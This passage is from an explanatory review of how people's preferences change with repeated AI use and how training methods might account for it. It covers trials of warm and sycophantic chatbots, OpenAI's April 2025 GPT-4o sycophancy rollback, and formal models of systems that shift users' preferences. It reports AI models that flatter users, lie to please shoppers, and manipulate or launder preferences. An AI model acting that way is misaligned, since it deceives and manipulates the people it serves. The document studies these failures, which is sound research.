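The researchers describe the 23% whose liking fell while their wanting rose as showing signs of dependency. But wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so about 28% would show this combination if the two trends were unrelated. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. As with the tofu eaters, even a very small trend counted as a rise or a fall.

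The pattern was more common with the warmer versions, by about one extra person in every 23. It appeared in one extra person in every 11 among those who had both a warmer version and emotional conversations, compared with those who had neither. Random assignment makes these comparisons fairer than the overall percentages. But the warmer versions lost appeal on average, so more of their users would have ended up in the bottom row even if warmth had no effect on wanting. These figures therefore add little to the averages.

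Using the warmer versions for a month did not measurably improve people's mental or social health more than using the cooler ones. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. Immediately after a conversation, people felt about 2.5 points better with a warmer version than with a cooler one, but this benefit shrank over the month.

### How far the trial's results extend

The trial used one model, which was much smaller than the leading systems of 2025. Paying participants for daily sessions also kept them from stopping, which is one of the main ways people deal with boredom. Ordinary users can take a break or use an assistant for something else, much as people in the meat-substitute study cooked different meals around the same product. Their liking may therefore decline more slowly than that of participants who had to attend every weekday.

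Ordinary users also choose which AI to talk to. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then assigned them one of the two at random. People generally rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had preferred the AI. Kirk and colleagues gave people a version at random, so they may have underestimated how much warmth appeals to those who seek it out.

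Annotators compare two versions side by side, but nobody in the main trial did. Side-by-side comparison would have reduced the effect of people using the scale differently, but it would also have drawn attention to the difference in warmth. So it is unclear whether the preference would have weakened as much in paired choices as it did in ratings.

Wanting is harder to measure than liking because "wanting", in Berridge's sense, is a drive that people may not notice. Sadness at the end of a week is a conscious feeling, so counting how often people opened the app without being paid or reminded would be a closer measure of wanting.

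### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

While this trial was running, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers.

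Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests measure clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

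The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

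OpenAI's accounts don't show that users enjoyed the flattery at first and then got sick of it, which would have been a case of premise 5 failing. They contain no ratings from the same users over time, and the company changed its mind only three days after the release began. Users in the A/B test may have gone on liking the model. The full release reached a far larger and more varied group, including people in distress, for whom agreement could be dangerous after a single conversation. OpenAI was also judging the model against its own published principles, which discourage sycophancy however much users enjoy it.

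The episode is better evidence about approval than about exposure. The clicks came from users asking their own questions, so the problem wasn't an artificial setting or annotators who didn't care about the answer. OpenAI used this approval as a new training signal and released a model that it rejected within days. It is unclear how much the signal contributed to the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

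In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This would detect users who got bored and left. But return visits are as much evidence of wanting as of liking or benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer versions increased people's wish for AI companionship even as those versions became less engaging. A company that rewarded return visits could therefore repeat the mistake over a longer period.

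### Later studies of repeated use

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that tested agreement separately from other kinds of warmth. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The three versions had the same instructions on tone. Participants with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions.

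People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one from the start, and the gap grew. This conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people felt less understood as the weeks went by. The results may differ because participants were asked after every conversation in one trial and once a week in the other, or because half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were debating policy. People may also tire of jokes and invented memories sooner than they tire of agreement. If so, the fading appeal of warmth won't protect users from sycophancy.

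By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. The statistical analysis linked this lower satisfaction to how close the AI came to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did. Using the AI may have changed the standard by which they judged other conversations, and ratings of the AI alone would not show such a change.

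In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions briefly and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Nobody made this choice after three weeks of use, although that would have tested premise 5 directly.

Shi and colleagues found that using AI can change which source of support people prefer. They analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The results depended on the topic the researchers assigned.

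| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily contact with ChatGPT therefore changed people's preference only when they talked about personal matters or were free to do so. A weakness is that the groups already differed at the start by more than random assignment would normally produce. The final analysis included fewer than 40% of the people who enrolled, which may explain the imbalance. However, Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preferences, and the groups moved further apart, whereas regression to the mean would have brought them closer together.

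Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had earlier reported other results from the same trial. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have caused the longer use. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned personal topics were less emotionally dependent than those with open-ended ones, although their preference for AI had risen at least as much. Choosing an AI for a certain purpose is evidently different from feeling unable to do without it, so a single measure of wanting can't capture both.

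A month is short compared with how long people use these products. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using it. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and tended to use it more for companionship later.

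At the second survey, people who used the AI more tended to spend less time with other people and have lower well-being. The researchers measured all three at the same time, so they can't tell whether the AI replaced human company or lonely people turned to the AI. The survey also measured how much people used the service and what for, but not how much they enjoyed it. The three-quarters who were still using it may have liked it as much as they had a year before, or they may have kept using it while enjoying it less.

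## Learning methods that let preferences change

A standard reward model gives an output the same score regardless of the date, the user, or how often that user has encountered something similar. Keswani and colleagues, who collected the repeated choices between kidney patients, warn that shifting preferences undermine this kind of training. Researchers have tried giving old judgments less weight, inferring preferences from a few recent choices, modelling what a person has already consumed, and asking for a judgment later. Most of these methods need information that preference datasets usually lack.

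### Giving recent judgments more weight

If old judgments may no longer describe what people want, a developer can make them count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), which they first proposed in 2024. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on time:

P(A over B at time t) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A, t) − r(B, t))))

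The aim is to learn the current scores. Training works as in DPO, except that it multiplies the loss from each comparison by γ^k, where k is the comparison's age in time steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, with an age of 0, keep their full weight. If γ is 0.95, a comparison 20 steps old keeps about 36% of its weight and one 50 steps old keeps about 8%. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

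In one experiment, the researchers randomly spread 10,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset over 100 time steps. One reward model labeled the comparisons up to a certain step, and a different one labeled the rest. The researchers then trained a small Llama 2 model on this data and tested it on the newer preferences. In the hardest version, the two reward models disagreed about every training pair.

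| Step at which the labels switched | New labels as a share of the data | New labels as a share of the weight, with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

After a switch at step 81, ordinary DPO gets four old labels for every new one, so it learns the old preference. NS-DPO discounts the old labels, which gives the new ones most of the weight. It stayed above 50% accuracy in all the versions, and its lead over the ordinary methods reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and most labels changed. NS-DPO did about as well as DPO when no more than 70% of the labels changed.

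Another experiment used survey answers on global issues and shifted the preferences step by step from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the effect of time, hardly helped. One likely reason is that the model was tested at step 101, for which it had seen no judgments.

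The researchers created the drift in these experiments by swapping reward models or blending national surveys, rather than observing people whose preferences changed, so they knew its size and timing. In a third experiment, they calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would usually not know. Their theory also sets γ using a known limit on how much preferences can change in total. If γ is too high, the model learns outdated preferences, and if it is too low, the model learns from very little data.

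The second risk is larger than it may look. With γ at 0.95 and 100 steps of data, the random error is about as large as if the developer had kept only 39% of the comparisons. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when applying NS-DPO to data without drift, but their labels came from a reward model and were presumably consistent. People sometimes contradict themselves, so discounting their answers reduces accuracy more. A single γ also discounts all judgments at the same rate, even those about whether a sum is correct.

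Outdated answers can also lead a system to ask poor questions next. Active learning uses the answers so far to pick the next question that should reveal the most. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who compared pairs of cases, such as patients waiting for a kidney, by adding up weighted features. The simulated people changed their weights once, at question 10, 20 or 30 out of 50. Some began to consider only one feature, some began to consider more features, and others switched to entirely new priorities.

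With five features, the better of two active methods recovered well when preferences changed. When people narrowed their priorities at question 10 to the feature they already cared about most, it overtook random questioning again within ten more questions. When they switched to new priorities, it took up to 20. With ten features, it did no better than random questioning after such a switch, and sometimes did worse, because the earlier answers had steered it towards questions that were no longer informative. All the methods gave those answers full weight. Discounting them might speed up recovery, but a developer would still need to suspect that preferences had changed.

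### Inferring preferences from a few recent choices

A developer could train a reward model to work out someone's preferences from examples, instead of retraining it whenever preferences change. Language models do something similar, called in-context learning, when they pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) apply this to preferences in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They train a model on many people's choices, then give it a handful of choices from someone new and have it predict that person's next choice without updating its parameters.

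A handful of choices shows which options someone prefers but gives little information about how strongly. Response times can help measure that strength, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of such decisions, evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it crosses a threshold. The evidence crosses the threshold sooner when the difference between the options is bigger.

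If picking A counts as 1 and picking B as −1, the average answer divided by the average time is exactly twice the score gap in the version of the model that Sun and colleagues use.

| Score gap in favour of A | Average answer | Average time (arbitrary units) | Answer ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.231 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.151 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.083 | 12 |

Someone with a gap of 3 picks A 95% of the time and someone with a gap of 6 nearly always does, so ten choices from each would probably look similar. But the second person decides in slightly more than half the time.

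Sun and colleagues go further and argue that choices alone can't be enough, even with unlimited data. But their proof covers only a simplified model that has to turn average answers into scores by multiplying them by fixed numbers, which can't undo the curve in the table's second column. The Bradley–Terry formula can, and it recovers a gap of 1.39 from an 80:20 split without response times. Response times are useful because they reduce the number of choices needed.

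In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, adding response times raised accuracy from 69% to 88% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 93% to 91% for people like those in the training data.

The researchers also used choices that 42 real people had made between gambles, each of which gave one of two foods at random. They held back a few participants to serve as new people.

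| Example choices from the new people | Accuracy without response times | Accuracy with response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 61% |
| 8 | 63% | 67% |
| 16 | 63% | 71% |

These gains are modest, and the task was easier than learning someone's tastes. Participants had already rated every food from −10 to 10, and the model received those ratings, so it had to infer only how people weighed the better food in a gamble against the worse one. The experiment also tested new people, not people whose tastes had changed. Such a person resembles a new one only if all the examples date from after the change, and the method cannot identify which ones do.

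Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times differently, to estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous annotators who may each make only one choice. They note that the standard datasets for language models don't yet include response times, although recording them would take almost no effort.

Interpreting response times is harder. Echenique and colleagues assume that all annotators have the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. An annotator who clicks carelessly after two seconds would therefore seem to have a strong preference, and one who reads two long outputs properly would seem to have a weak one. The simple model also implies that a person takes equally long, on average, whichever option they pick. In the smaller kidney study, however, people took about 50% longer on one contested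 pair when they went against their usual choice. Slow, undecided people may have made most of those reversals, but if individuals do hesitate before an unusual choice, the formulas would need to change.

### Keeping track of what someone has already had

To predict when a person will be ready for something again, a system needs a model of satiation, which neither discounting nor recent examples provide. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, built one to recommend things such as songs or meals. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the payoffs. In a rebounding bandit, an option's payoff falls each time the system picks it and recovers while the system picks others.

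Each option has a base level of enjoyment and a satiation level, s, which starts at zero. With example numbers, and leaving out the random variation in the full model, the rules are:

s(t + 1) = 0.5 × (s(t) + 1) if the person consumes the option at time t

s(t + 1) = 0.5 × s(t) if they don't

enjoyment = base − 2 × s(t)

Suppose option A has a base of 10 and option B has a base of 9. Someone who gets A every day enjoys it at 10, then 9, 8.5 and 8.25, and eventually settles at 8. Someone who gets B every day settles at 7. If the two options alternate, satiation with each option when it returns settles at a third of the level that daily repetition produces, so the person enjoys A at about 9.3 and B at about 8.3.

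| Policy | Average enjoyment in the long run |
|---|---|
| Always B | 7.00 |
| Always A | 8.00 |
| Random choice each day, with A 62.5% of the time | 8.56 |
| Whichever option is more enjoyable that day | 8.81 |
| Alternate A and B | 8.83 |

A fixed ranking of A and B can't produce the alternating policy, because only one of them can be on top, and always serving that one gives 8 or 7. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can supply some variety without keeping a record of past choices. But random choice sometimes serves the same thing several times in a row, and even the best random mix reaches only 8.56.

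Picking whatever is most enjoyable at the moment is almost as good as alternating. It settles into a cycle of A, A, B, because on the second day A is still slightly more enjoyable than B, even though waiting another day would let A recover further. Liu and colleagues show that this short-sighted policy is the best possible when all the options have the same base and the same rates of satiation and recovery, but not in general. Planning ahead does better. In their simulations, finding the best plan for 30 rounds with five options took a computer nearly 27 minutes, while planning in blocks of up to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and gave similar results.

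The example also shows why a comparison between A and B is hard to interpret without knowing what the person has recently had. If two people have the same tastes, but one has just had a week of A and the other a week of B, the first will prefer B by about 9 to 8 and the second will prefer A by about 10 to 7. A reward model trained on their answers alone would treat this difference as noise.

To learn the satiation rates, the system serves each option many times in a row and records how far enjoyment has dropped since the first serving. For A, the drops are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each drop is half the previous one plus 1, so a line fitted to each drop against the previous one has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1. The slope is the share of satiation that remains after each step, and dividing the intercept by the slope gives the 2 in the enjoyment formula.

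This would be difficult with real people because the system has to bore them deliberately to measure how quickly they lose interest. It also treats the first rating as the exact base level. If chance raised that rating by a point, every later drop would look a point too large. Regression to the mean can similarly make people who like a smell seem to tire of it.

The study was entirely simulated. In its model, enjoyment can never rise above the base level, so the model can't represent people who come to like fava beans by eating them. Each option also satiates separately, although Liu and colleagues point out that someone who is sick of one restaurant's pizza will probably avoid another pizzeria too. This limitation matters even more for AI systems, which rarely write exactly the same answer twice. Users repeatedly encounter features of style, such as jokes or flattery, so a developer would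 have to decide which features to count before modelling how people tire of them.

### Asking again later

A simpler idea is to wait before asking. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that training methods for language models use only immediate preferences, and proposes adding long-term measures, such as whether users are losing skills, to the reward. But waiting is slow, and a developer can't ethically let people make bad decisions just to learn what they regret.

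Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid this problem with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and only then does an evaluator judge the conversation. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the chatbot falsely says that one has it. An evaluator who judged the conversation immediately would reward the lie because the shopper is pleased, but not after the simulation shows that the television lacks 8K.

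The researchers trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using AI models to play both the users and the evaluators. With continued training on immediate feedback, users' satisfaction rose but their real outcomes got worse. Training on hindsight feedback improved both.

They then recruited 200 people to shop for imaginary products with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 when they decided whether to buy. Buyers learned whether the product met their assigned requirement, and could then return it. Afterward, everyone rated the chatbot again.

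| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The results are strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but they aren't evidence about changing tastes. Hindsight simulation corrects mistaken forecasts. The shoppers wanted the same features throughout and only learned later whether they had got them.

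A simulator could describe a user's twentieth conversation with a flattering assistant, but the same method could deal with boredom only if the simulator also predicted how people feel by then. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator with some errors is still useful, because the chatbot can't influence those errors and so gains no reward by misleading the user. That argument holds for a television's resolution, but if the simulator wrongly predicts that people never tire of flattery, training will still reward flattery. People can't reliably supply these forecasts either, as the week-long yogurt experiments showed.

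A few researchers have begun to collect real later judgments. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with a chatbot soon after it happens. It asks them to rate the conversation again when an email on a similar subject appears, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

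Trust fell in 32 conversations and rose in eight. It was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), and with five measures, the chance of at least one such result by luck alone could be more than 20%. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were also downward, but this wasn't significant, presumably because so few people took part. The repeated surveys may also have changed how people judged. One participant said the surveys had made them notice how often the chatbot affirmed whatever they said.

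The reasons people gave are more informative than the statistics. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, and a colleague then pointed out that the policy no longer existed. The later rating again reflects new knowledge rather than a change in taste. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't use the ratings to train a model and don't say whether the earlier or the later rating should count as correct.

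An assistant can also update what it knows about a person each time they correct it. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, gave assistants a written memory for each user. In their example, an assistant asks Kate what she likes to drink and records "Coke". The next day it brings her Coke, but she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, which it adds to its memory. Later, when she is sleepy, it brings her tea and learns that she now prefers coffee.

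The researchers prove that an assistant can't follow such changes just by asking for clarification when it is unsure. After Kate's taste changes, the assistant is confident but wrong, so it doesn't ask. If it serves 100 drinks and her preference changes halfway through, it makes 50 mistakes without corrections and one with them. The assistant could also discover the change by occasionally asking when it is confident, but the proof doesn't cover this.

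The proof assumes that users report every mistake and that their preferences stay fixed between a limited number of changes. Satiation violates the second assumption, because under the A, A, B cycle the more enjoyable option changes twice every three days. An assistant that rewrote its memory after each correction would keep recording a preference that was about to change. In simulated tests with household robots and online shopping, assistants that used both questions and corrections did better than those that used only one. However, the users' tastes in these tests changed between separate phases, which suits this method.

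### What a developer has to record

These methods follow different kinds of change because they use different information.

| Method | What the developer must record | What it can follow | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting old judgments | The date of each judgment | Changes shared by most people | Changes that depend on each person's use |
| Inferring from recent choices | Each person's latest choices, ideally with response times | Whatever those choices already reflect | Changes still to come |
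| Modelling satiation | Every exposure, when it happened and how much the person enjoyed it | Boredom and recovery | Liking that grows with exposure |
| Simulating hindsight | Decisions and their likely outcomes | Mistaken forecasts | Changes in taste, unless the simulator includes them |
| Asking again or accepting corrections | A later judgment linked to the first | Any change that people report | Why they changed |

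Dates are the easiest of these to collect, but using them as a rough measure of exposure can be badly misleading. Suppose 80% of new users prefer a chatty answer to a plain one, but only 40% of long-standing users do, and neither figure changes during the year. If new users make up three-quarters of the people giving feedback in January but only a quarter in December, the overall share who prefer the chatty answer falls from 70% to 50%.

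| Month | New users | Long-standing users | Overall share preferring the chatty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| December | 25% | 75% | 50% |

A developer who looked only at dates would conclude that the public was coming to like chatty answers less. If the developer discounted old judgments, the reward model would learn that the two answers are about equally good, which is wrong for both groups. A model that was given each person's exposure as context could learn a gap of 1.39 in favour of the chatty answer for new users and 0.41 in favour of the plain one for the rest, and it would be right in both months.

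It is just as easy to miss a real change in preferences. If a company hires new annotators every month and 80% of each new group prefers the chatty answer, the data will show no drift, and no value of γ will reveal that users lose interest after a few weeks. If the company keeps the same annotators all year, their exposure will rise with the date, so it won't be able to tell personal boredom from a change in fashion. It could separate the two by starting annotators in different months, then comparing annotators with the same exposure on different dates and annotators with different exposure on the same date.

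A simple count of past exposures isn't enough either, because satiation wears off. After someone who had tired of option A goes a month without it, their enjoyment will be back at 10, but discounting older ratings would give the most weight to their latest ones, of about 8. The developer needs to know both the number of exposures and when each happened. Some exposures will be missing from the developer's data, since a person may have spent the month talking to another company's equally chatty assistant.

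## Which preference an AI system should serve when preferences change

Even with a record of when each exposure happened and how much the person enjoyed it, a developer has to decide which of the person's changing preferences the system should serve, because the record can't determine that.

### Twenty meals

Suppose an AI system plans 20 meals for someone and can serve either bread or a fermented dish at each meal. The person always rates bread +1. They rate the dish −2 the first five times they eat it and +3 from then on.

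| Tastes used to judge all 20 meals | Dish every time | Bread every time |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at the first meal | −40 | 20 |
| Those held at each meal | 35 | 20 |
| Those held after the last meal | 60 | 20 |

The total of 35 comes from five meals at −2 and fifteen at +3. If each meal is scored by the person's tastes at the time, the dish's total doesn't pass bread's until the thirteenth meal, so a system planning only 12 meals would never serve the dish.

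Most people would call this an acquired taste and might thank whoever talked them into it. A snack with a habit-forming additive could get the same ratings if people disliked it the first five times, then rated it +3 once the habit took hold. But the snack's maker would seem to have manipulated the people eating it. Because the ratings are identical, any rule for adding them up that recommends the dish also recommends the snack. Other measurements might separate the two cases, for example if snack eaters wanted the snack more than they liked it.

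### When the system can change the reward

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of such cases called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning, has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a single reward function that scores what happens. The dynamic-reward version adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which cover anything that affects the person's judgment, including beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

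P(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

In the meal example, θ can be the number of times the person has eaten the dish. The same action can then have several scores. Serving the dish at the tenth meal scores −2 under the reward function for θ = 0 and +3 under the one for θ = 9.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob's scores depend on his state.

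| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 10 each time, for a total of 100. Showing the theories every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. A system trained to maximise the sum of Bob's enjoyment at each step would therefore convert him, even though those ten steps total −1,000 by his original preferences. Converting him gives the higher total if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on people's clicks have roughly this objective.

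### Eight ways to choose

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose scores count.

| Notion | Preferences that count | Would the system convert Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he holds at each step | Yes |
| Final reward | Those he holds at the end | Yes, even with only one step |
| Initial reward | Those he holds at the start | No |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | No |
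| Constrained real-time reward | Those he holds at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | No |
| Myopic reward | Those he holds now, ignoring all later steps | No |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to hold, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | No |

The answers are the same for the fermented dish if the person would otherwise have eaten bread. Only a system optimizing real-time or final reward would introduce the dish, unless the designers had decided in advance that the later taste was the correct one. A system optimizing either of those rewards would also introduce the snack.

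Some of the "no" answers depend on Bob starting in his natural state. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, a system using his initial preferences would keep him one, and would turn him back into one if he ever recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Serving initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it once he became one. An AI assistant that served his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him however miserable he got. An assistant based on natural shifts or myopic reward would give the same advice.

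The two notions that protect people most reliably do so by forbidding nearly every action. Under constrained real-time reward, the system should do nothing in all five examples the paper uses to compare the eight notions, and under ParetoUD it should do nothing in four. If Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher but would, whatever happens, prefer either career to staying stuck, ParetoUD allows the system to encourage one. But under ParetoUD the system couldn't serve the fermented dish even once, because the person's initial tastes favour bread.

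Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Diana, whose scores are identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the scores can do both.

One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, so the developer should add it. The researchers partly agree, but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that deals with millions of situations. Still, the example shows that the relevant difference between Bob and Diana must be something other than how much each approves before and after.

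### Comparing scores from different times

Another problem with real-time reward is that it adds up scores a person gave at different times. In another of the paper's examples, someone starts out rating inaction 5 and influence 0. After the system influences them, they rate inaction 25 and influence 20. They prefer inaction throughout, yet over ten steps a system earns 185 by influencing them at every step except the last, and only 50 by leaving them alone. The higher scores might mean that the person is happier, or only that they now rate more generously.

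Paired choices make this harder to check, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates only the differences between scores. Once the person has acquired the taste, their choices show that the dish scores 2 points higher than bread. Scores of +3 for the dish and +1 for bread fit those choices, but so do 0 and −2. With the second pair, 20 servings of the dish total −10 instead of 35, and a diet of bread scores higher. A developer can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that bread is equally enjoyable throughout, but the choices can't confirm that assumption.

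### The case for present preferences

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

Someone who favors present preferences would have the assistant place the order. On this view, people's authority over their own lives belongs to them as they are now, so refusing Alice because of what she wanted last month would be paternalistic. Many people seem to share the worry about interference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

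But Alice was also exercising her authority when she made the first request, which was meant solely to bind her later. Most of Read and van Leeuwen's office workers who had picked fruit in advance also changed their minds when the snacks arrived. Holding them to the fruit would have been interference because, unlike Alice, none of them had asked to be held to their choice.

The objection to paternalism also doesn't support maximising real-time reward, although both appeal to what people want at the time. A system maximising real-time reward would be paternalistic too, because it would serve the fermented dish at the first meal to someone who would rather have bread, on the grounds that their later enjoyment makes up for it. The objection supports doing what the person asks now, without planning to change what they ask for next. The person need not keep eating only bread, because people sometimes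 set out to change their own tastes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of practising an art form in order to appreciate it better.

A more serious difficulty is that the system may already have shaped the present preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes in a commercially or politically valuable direction while appearing to serve them. By the tenth snack, the maker has shaped what customers ask for, so meeting their requests serves the maker's aims.

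### Going back to the first preference

A developer could avoid laundering by using the preferences people had before they encountered the system, on the grounds that these were more their own. That works for Bob, but the "initial" preferences are only the ones people held when the developer started collecting data. By then, advertisers, friends and other AI systems had already influenced them.

Serving people's initial preferences can also prevent them from improving. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The same would happen with any skill or interest that people value only after some practice.

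### What the later self knows

The case for serving later preferences is that they are better informed. Someone who has eaten a dish 20 times knows what it is like, while a beginner has to guess, and people are bad at predicting how their tastes will change.

This is convincing when people have only learned a fact, like the shoppers who discovered that their television lacked 8K. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a developer can then assume the person had one underlying preference all along and try to serve what they would want if better informed. They argue that this approach fails for genuine changes in values, where the new preference is no better informed than the old one.

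The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied experiences that bring both kinds of change at once. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul defines a transformative experience as one that teaches you what your future self's life is like, which you couldn't have found out otherwise, and also changes who you are. Becoming a parent is a common example. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that many parents come to prefer having had that very child. Their preference is sincere, but the decision to have the child produced it, so it is weak evidence that the decision was right for the people they were before.

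Paul (2014) also imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. Your friends and family have all done it, and they tell you it's the best thing ever. They know what it is like and you don't, but they are judging it by the preferences they have as vampires.

People who eat the habit-forming snack every day also know far more about it than a beginner does, but the additive that led them to eat it so often has changed how they judge it. A developer who counts only informed preferences would therefore still count their preference for the snack.

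### When people adapt to what they can get

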